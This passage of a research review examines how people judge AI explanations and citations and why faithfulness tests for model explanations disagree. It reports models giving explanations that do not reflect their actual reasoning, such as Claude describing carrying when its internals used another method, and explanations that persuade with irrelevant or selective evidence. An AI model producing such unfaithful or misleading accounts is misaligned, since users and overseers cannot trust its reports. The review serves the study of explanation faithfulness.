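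Some explanations contained evidence against the answer they supported. One question asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The wrong answer was "yes", but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is just under half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions occurred in the explanations for only three of the 12 questions, so the difference may partly be due to the questions themselves.

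### Citations raise trust even when they don't fit

The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment were good, but deployed systems often cite sources that don't support their claims. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether the quality of citations affects trust. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some people received relevant citations, and others received random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

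Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for people's backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13 points. Ding and colleagues count this smaller effect as an increase, but the estimates are uncertain enough that it could be due to chance.

People who checked citations trusted the answers less, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, as Ding and colleagues' theory predicts. "Checking" also meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address, which people did for just 9.8% of the answers that had citations.

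A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that bad citations raise trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Some answers had reference links, randomly assigned to be valid or invalid (broken or made up), but the text stayed the same. Links increased people's trust and their willingness to share the answer, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones. Links can therefore make an answer more credible without adding evidence. However, the increase in trust was significant for only three of the nine topics when each was analyzed separately, and the experiment didn't measure whether people accepted wrong answers.

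Users' choices between competing systems suggest the same. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who compared answers from two unnamed AI search systems. People tended to prefer the answer with more citations. For about 800 conversations, a language model labelled whether each cited page supported its claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. In a statistical model of the votes, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

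These results are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. For example, one company's system won more often when it searched more widely, which also tends to produce more citations. But if developers train models on votes like these, the training could reward irrelevant citations almost as much as good ones.

Citations may also give people a false idea of how the system works. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people thought ChatGPT's explanations were somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. One of them took a citation to mean that the information had come from that source.

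### The errors that readers miss

Some flaws in an explanation are much easier to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one case each, with a picture, a short description of a moral situation, and a model's reasoning and verdict. They started with sound reasoning, then in most cases removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. People then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and would trust the system.

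| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people didn't notice a missing step like the one in the hydrant fact. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating, so not reporting it wasn't a mistake in those cases. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in ordinary reasoning from six models, occurring in roughly 56% to 68% of the examples.

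People who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12, about the same as people who had read sound reasoning (3.23). Those who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99. People who agreed with the verdict also reported fewer errors, with a correlation of −0.29. Park and colleagues caution that their study doesn't show that agreement makes people careless. They asked about errors before agreement, so noticing an error may have made people disagree.

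Confident wording made errors harder to catch. People reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% when it used phrases such as "without doubt". Their trust ratings hardly differed, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the effect.

Telling readers what to look for might help. When Park and colleagues gave the same task to language models, the models detected 31% of missing steps with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the kinds of error. The rate of false alarms was the same for both prompts. The researchers didn't test whether such instructions help people.

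### When checking is cheaper than solving

Checking takes time, and people often skip it. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and each wrong answer that a person accepts leads to 20 minutes of extra work. A check that always finds the error saves an average of two minutes per answer, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that.

Evidence is therefore most useful when checking it takes much less effort than finding the answer. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 is slow, but anyone told that they are 89 and 97 can confirm it in a minute. The hydrant fact is also easy to check for someone who has the photograph. A long physics derivation may not be easy to check, because a reader who can't solve the problem may not be able to judge the steps.

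Kim and colleagues' click data fit this account. When the system was wrong, people who opened at least one source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Across right and wrong answers, people who opened sources also spent about twice as long on each question (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08). People chose whether to click, so the ones who did may have been more careful to begin with. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, even though a single click could have led them to the answer.

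What readers already know also affects how much work it takes to check an answer. Palod and colleagues asked people before each answer whether they could solve the problem. Those who knew the solution judged 80.0% of answers correctly without an explanation, and no form of explanation improved on that. For those who thought they could solve it with more time, accuracy rose from 47.4% with the answer alone to between 61% and 64% with a trace, a one-sided explanation or arguments for and against. An explanation probably saves these readers the most work, since they can follow the steps but haven't found them. For those who couldn't solve the problem, accuracy rose from 46.7% to between 51% and 59%. The subgroups are small, so the pattern is only suggestive.

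PaperTrail shows that more detailed evidence doesn't always make checking easier. Its users liked the idea of a claim-by-claim breakdown, but it cluttered the screen and gave them a demanding task with little time to do it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think people kept the AI's text to avoid that work.

Explanations that direct readers to particular pieces of evidence may reduce the effort of checking an answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested fact-checking explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how they related to the system's verdict. People who received these explanations didn't accept wrong verdicts more often than people who received no explanation. Sun, describing the same study, adds that participants often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. People who reported relying more on the AI system used its explanations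 more, while those who reported relying on it less used the evidence more.

Sun also notes that earlier studies conflict. Explanations helped people use AI advice appropriately in some studies but increased over-reliance in others. Differences in the effort needed to check an answer could account for part of this disagreement. But Kim, Palod, Martin-Boyle and their colleagues didn't vary that effort while keeping everything else the same, so their results are only indirect evidence for this idea.

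*Show me the evidence* acknowledges that even when its evidence is easy to check, a system can pick out only what favours its verdict or quote a passage out of context. Checking an accurate but selective quotation may then make a reader more confident in a wrong answer.

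## What should be done when faithfulness tests disagree?

Users can check a supporting fact against its source, but finding out whether the model used the fact requires a test on the model, and two sensible tests can give opposite results. Suppose a model receives the hydrant question with three sentences in place of the photograph:

- "The red object is a fire hydrant."
- "The city reconnected the red object to the water main last week."
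- "Last year, the city disconnected the red object and used it as a decoration."

The model answers "firefighting" with a confidence of 0.90. One person offers the hydrant sentence as the model's reason, and another offers the reconnection sentence. The figures in the table are invented. They use the two deletion scores from earlier, where a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score are good.

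| Fact | Confidence with only this fact | Confidence without it | Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrant | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Reconnection | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The hydrant fact scores higher on sufficiency because a model given only that fact answers as though the hydrant works. The reconnection fact scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing it leaves the model with only the fact that the city disconnected the hydrant. Both scores are accurate, so more careful measurement wouldn't settle which fact is the better reason.

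### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that this can happen with three well-known tests: the two deletion scores and explanation infidelity. Explanation infidelity applies to explanations that give every part of the input an importance value. It measures how far those values are from the changes in the model's score when an experimenter alters the input.

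Their example is a model with four input features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations of this result. For the deletion scores, the rationale is the two highest-scoring features.

| Importance values | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
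| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The two tests rank the explanations in opposite order. The values 12, 3, 2 and 1 match the drops exactly, so their infidelity is zero, but the model loses 19 of its 20 points when it keeps only the two features with the highest values. The values 2, 4, 3 and 1 have an infidelity of 25.5, which is the average squared error, (10² + 1² + 1² + 0²) / 4. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The proof shows that such reversals are possible but doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

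### Three choices within a test

According to Shanklin and colleagues, tests of this kind differ in three choices:

- **The comparisons (ν).** The test needs altered inputs to compare with the original, such as the input without the rationale.
- **The assessment (ℓ).** Some response by the model has to count in the explanation's favour, such as a large drop in confidence.
- **The aggregation (𝒜).** The test has to combine the results of all the comparisons into one number, usually by averaging them.

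In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation *e* is:

Faith(*e*; *x*, *s*) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω; *s*)

Here *x* is the original input, *s* is the model's score for its answer, and ω is one comparison drawn from ν. Faithfulness combines the assessments of how the model's score responds to the chosen comparisons. Comprehensiveness for the reconnection fact uses only one comparison, the input without that fact, so its value is that single assessment, 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Sufficiency instead uses the input with only the fact, and its assessment is higher when the score stays high.

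Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form. Some of the tests differ only slightly. For example, two disturb the features that an explanation ranks highest, but one counts only a fall in the model's score as favourable, while the other counts any change. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* that this choice greatly affected their results. They counted only falls, because a rise in the model's confidence after its explanation is corrupted is no evidence that the model relied on the explanation.

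The choices stay open because a highlighted sentence can mean either that the answer depends on it or that it is enough for the answer. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people have to decide which meaning applies from the purpose of the explanation. Their formula covers only importance values and rationales, and only tests that change the input but not the model.

### Reasons for refusing credit

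Shanklin and colleagues applied this idea to a case where the law governs the explanation. A US lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice with the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under it, the lender also can't leave out a principal reason, but doesn't have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant or use a particular method to choose the reasons.

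Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed this method for lenders that use complex models:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, in every possible order, and average how much each switch changes the predicted risk. This average is called a Shapley value.
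4. Name the factors with the largest averages in the notice.

The setting largely determines which reference profile to use. A notice explains why the lender refused an application it might have approved, and one of its purposes is to show applicants where they fell short. Both points favour a profile that only just qualifies. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also supports this choice, since it compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. The law doesn't rule that out, since the other example method compares the applicant with the average of all applicants.

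There is no settled way to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk from correcting this factor alone |
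|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails when an answer is overdetermined. If two factors are both bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither any weight.

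The law requires the principal reasons but doesn't define "principal" precisely enough to decide between these rankings. In this example, the conflict disappears if the notice has room for all four factors. Shanklin and colleagues examined only the choice of comparisons and left the assessment and aggregation for later work.

### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that most tests of written explanations measure *self-consistency*, or whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. These tests compare a model's outputs before and after a change, without examining how the model produced them. The outputs could fit together even if the model produced its answers and explanations by separate processes.

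Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 shows how faithfulness tests could disagree. Claude said it carried the 1. Carrying gives the right result for any sum, so the explanation fits every sum the model gets right, but tracing the model's internals revealed a different method.

To show how much the tests disagree, Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight of them on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table gives the percentage of examples that passed each of six tests on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

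| Test | What the experimenter does | What counts as a pass | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Edits | Inserts words into the question | The answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the words | 65 | 58 |
| Biasing Features | Suggests an answer | The answer stays the same, or the reasoning mentions the suggestion | 1 | 100 |
| Early Answering | Cuts the reasoning short | The answer changes | 53 | 0 |
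| Filler Tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The answer changes | 57 | 0 |
| Adding Mistakes | Inserts a mistake into the reasoning | The answer changes | 58 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the start of the reasoning | The answer stays the same | 47 | 100 |

GPT-2, an old and weak model, rarely changed its answer in response to altered reasoning or suggested answers. It therefore scored 100 on Biasing Features and Paraphrasing, where an unchanged answer is enough to pass, and 0 on the three tests that require a changed one. Because both scores result from this unresponsiveness, they are weak evidence about its explanations.

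Some disagreement is also expected because the tests measure different things. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which means that the explanation reflects how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning. An explanation that comes after the answer can have only explanatory faithfulness. Counterfactual Edits tests for explanatory faithfulness, whereas Filler Tokens tests whether the answer depends on the text. A model that recognises a hydrant at once and then writes "this is a hydrant" could therefore be right to pass Counterfactual Edits and fail Filler Tokens.

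Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each word of the input contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. Suppose the word "red" accounts for 0.8 of the contribution to the answer and "hydrant" for 0.2, while for the explanation the figures are 0.1 and 0.9. The measure is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) / (√(0.8² + 0.2²) × √(0.1² + 0.9²)) = 0.35

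Identical lists would score 1, so 0.35 suggests that the model relied on different words for the explanation than for the answer. But a model can rely on the same words for both and use them differently, and Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency.

### Replies to the objection

Some researchers accept the description but deny that it is a defect. *Self-CTRL* treats faithful explanation as consistency between what a model says about its behaviour in one conversation and what it does in another. If a model says it refuses requests that involve cultural discrimination, that statement is useful only if it predicts the refusals. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) takes a similar view of tests on reasoning traces and proposes training models on those tests. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improve predictions of a model's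 answers, which supports this view when prediction is the goal.

Consistency between a model's explanations and its behaviour is less convincing for someone who wants to know how the model reached an answer. Training for consistency can change the behaviour to fit the explanation. A model that learns to refuse whatever it says it refuses has become more predictable, but it may not know any better why it refuses.

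Another option is to intervene on the model itself. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) describes training a model to forget the content of one reasoning step, then asking the question again. If the answer changes, the model had probably used that content. Forgetting certain steps also made the model write out an argument for a different answer. People often did not find the most influential steps plausible. Unlearning tests the model's workings more directly than editing its input does, but training a model to forget one thing may damage other things it has learned.

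Behavioural tests still have value despite Parcalabescu and Frank's objection. Parcalabescu and Frank describe self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness, so a failure would count against an explanation. Failures need careful interpretation, though, because a model's answers can vary by chance. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the theory behind many tests assumes two models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A language model that answers the same question differently on two runs doesn't fit that assumption.

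### Testing the tests

Another way to choose between tests is to try them on cases where the model's reason is already known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this for methods that highlight important words in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They inserted made-up words into film reviews and other texts so that, for example, the order of two made-up words determined the right label. A model trained on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts labelled at least 99.7% of new altered texts correctly, while a model trained only on the ordinary texts got 50%, which is chance. The first model must therefore have been using the made-up words, so a good method should rank them as the most important.

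Some of the most popular methods did poorly even on simple planted shortcuts, while one that other researchers had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT, a widely used language model. This kind of test is limited because planted shortcuts are much simpler than most real reasons.

Zaman and Srivastava extended the idea to tests of written explanations. Their method works as follows:

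1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Make two versions of a model, one with the false fact that she is a researcher and the other with the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons.
3. Give the researcher version two explanations, "Rihanna is a researcher" and "Rihanna is a lawyer". Only the explanation about the researcher is faithful to it.
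4. Check which explanation the faithfulness test scores higher.

*Diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which the test scores the faithful explanation higher, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. In most of the experiments, the researchers supplied the false facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the Filler Tokens test did best overall, and that tests with graded scores generally did better than pass-or-fail tests. But the lead Filler Tokens had in diagnosticity depended heavily on the experimental conditions.

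| Model and setup | Checking facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.578 | 0.934 | 0.663 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.692 | 0.358 | 0.942 | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.538 | 0.218 | 0.903 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, facts changed in its weights | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, explanations by the model | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |

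On analogies, the test was nearly always right with the smallest model but wrong in almost four out of five pairs with the largest. Failed edits might explain some of this, because a model may not accept a false fact about a famous capital. But the edits seemed to work better in larger models, where the test did worse. When the model wrote its own explanations, which is the case that matters in practice, Filler Tokens was close to guessing. Paraphrasing did best in that case, with scores from 0.510 to 0.670.

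Filler Tokens may perform unevenly because of how it works. The graded version takes the model's confidence with the explanation and subtracts its confidence when dots replace the explanation. The dots are much the same for both explanations, so the test mostly gives the higher score to whichever explanation leaves the model more confident. An explanation that matches a fact in the prompt will often increase confidence, but a persuasive explanation that the model never used might also do so.

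Another benchmark, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), compares tests with human labels of individual reasoning traces as faithful or unfaithful. Among the tests that alter the reasoning or use the model's probabilities, Adding Mistakes agreed best with the labels on logic questions for three of four models. But its agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.12 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.30 for GPT-4o. For the fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 0.06, behind Early Answering at 0.13. Unfaithful reasoning was also harder to detect in questions that depend on knowledge and with more advanced models.

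The people who wrote these labels couldn't observe how the model decided, so the labels, unlike a planted shortcut, don't provide a known reason for its answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined a benchmark with such labels and found that 233 of the 340 traces labelled unfaithful, or 69%, ended in a wrong answer. The labellers may therefore have marked some traces as unfaithful because the reasoning was bad. If so, a test that correctly passed a faithful account of bad reasoning would be scored as wrong.

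A test can even rate the less faithful model as more faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models on questions where a hint had changed their answers. One test measured how far a model's answer shifted when it could no longer use its written reasoning. The shift should have been larger for the more faithful model, but it was smaller.

### One right measure, or one for each use?

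Parcalabescu and Frank think no one has yet found a true measure of faithfulness, and suggest looking for one inside models. Shanklin and colleagues expect several legitimate measures to remain, because the right one depends on what an explanation claims and what people use it for. Sun also concludes that no single measure is enough for every task.

The example of the reconnected hydrant supports Shanklin and colleagues. The reconnection fact shows which report to verify before relying on the answer, because the answer does not hold without it. The hydrant fact is the one to look at when asking how little information the model needs. Both questions are legitimate, and no discovery about the model would change that.

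But differences in purpose don't justify every disagreement between tests. Filler Tokens fails at its own task when it gives the higher score to an explanation that contradicts the fact the model was given. Some explanations also make a definite claim about how the model reached its answer, such as Claude's statement that it carried the 1. The truth of such a claim doesn't depend on what the user wants it for, and checking it may require evidence from inside the model. Shanklin and colleagues' formula doesn't cover that evidence, so it can't settle a conflict between a behavioural test and an internal one.

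*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model to do better on one test that alters its input or reasoning didn't always improve its results on other such tests. The tests may measure different things, or they may just be noisy. Training based on what the model's parameters contain more consistently improved results on both parameter-based tests and tests that alter the input or reasoning, which suggests that the two kinds have something in common. The study covered three models and two datasets.

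A developer or auditor with conflicting results should first write down what the explanation is supposed to establish and set aside tests of anything else. They should preferably do this before seeing the scores, since a lender who chooses a test afterwards can pick the one that favours its notices. They then need to try the remaining tests on similar questions and a similar model, using reasons that the experimenter has planted. If tests that pass this trial still disagree, averaging them won't help, because an average of scores for two different claims measures neither. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* recommends using several kinds of test instead of relying on hint-based tests alone, but that is useful only if the developer reports each result separately, with the claim it tests.
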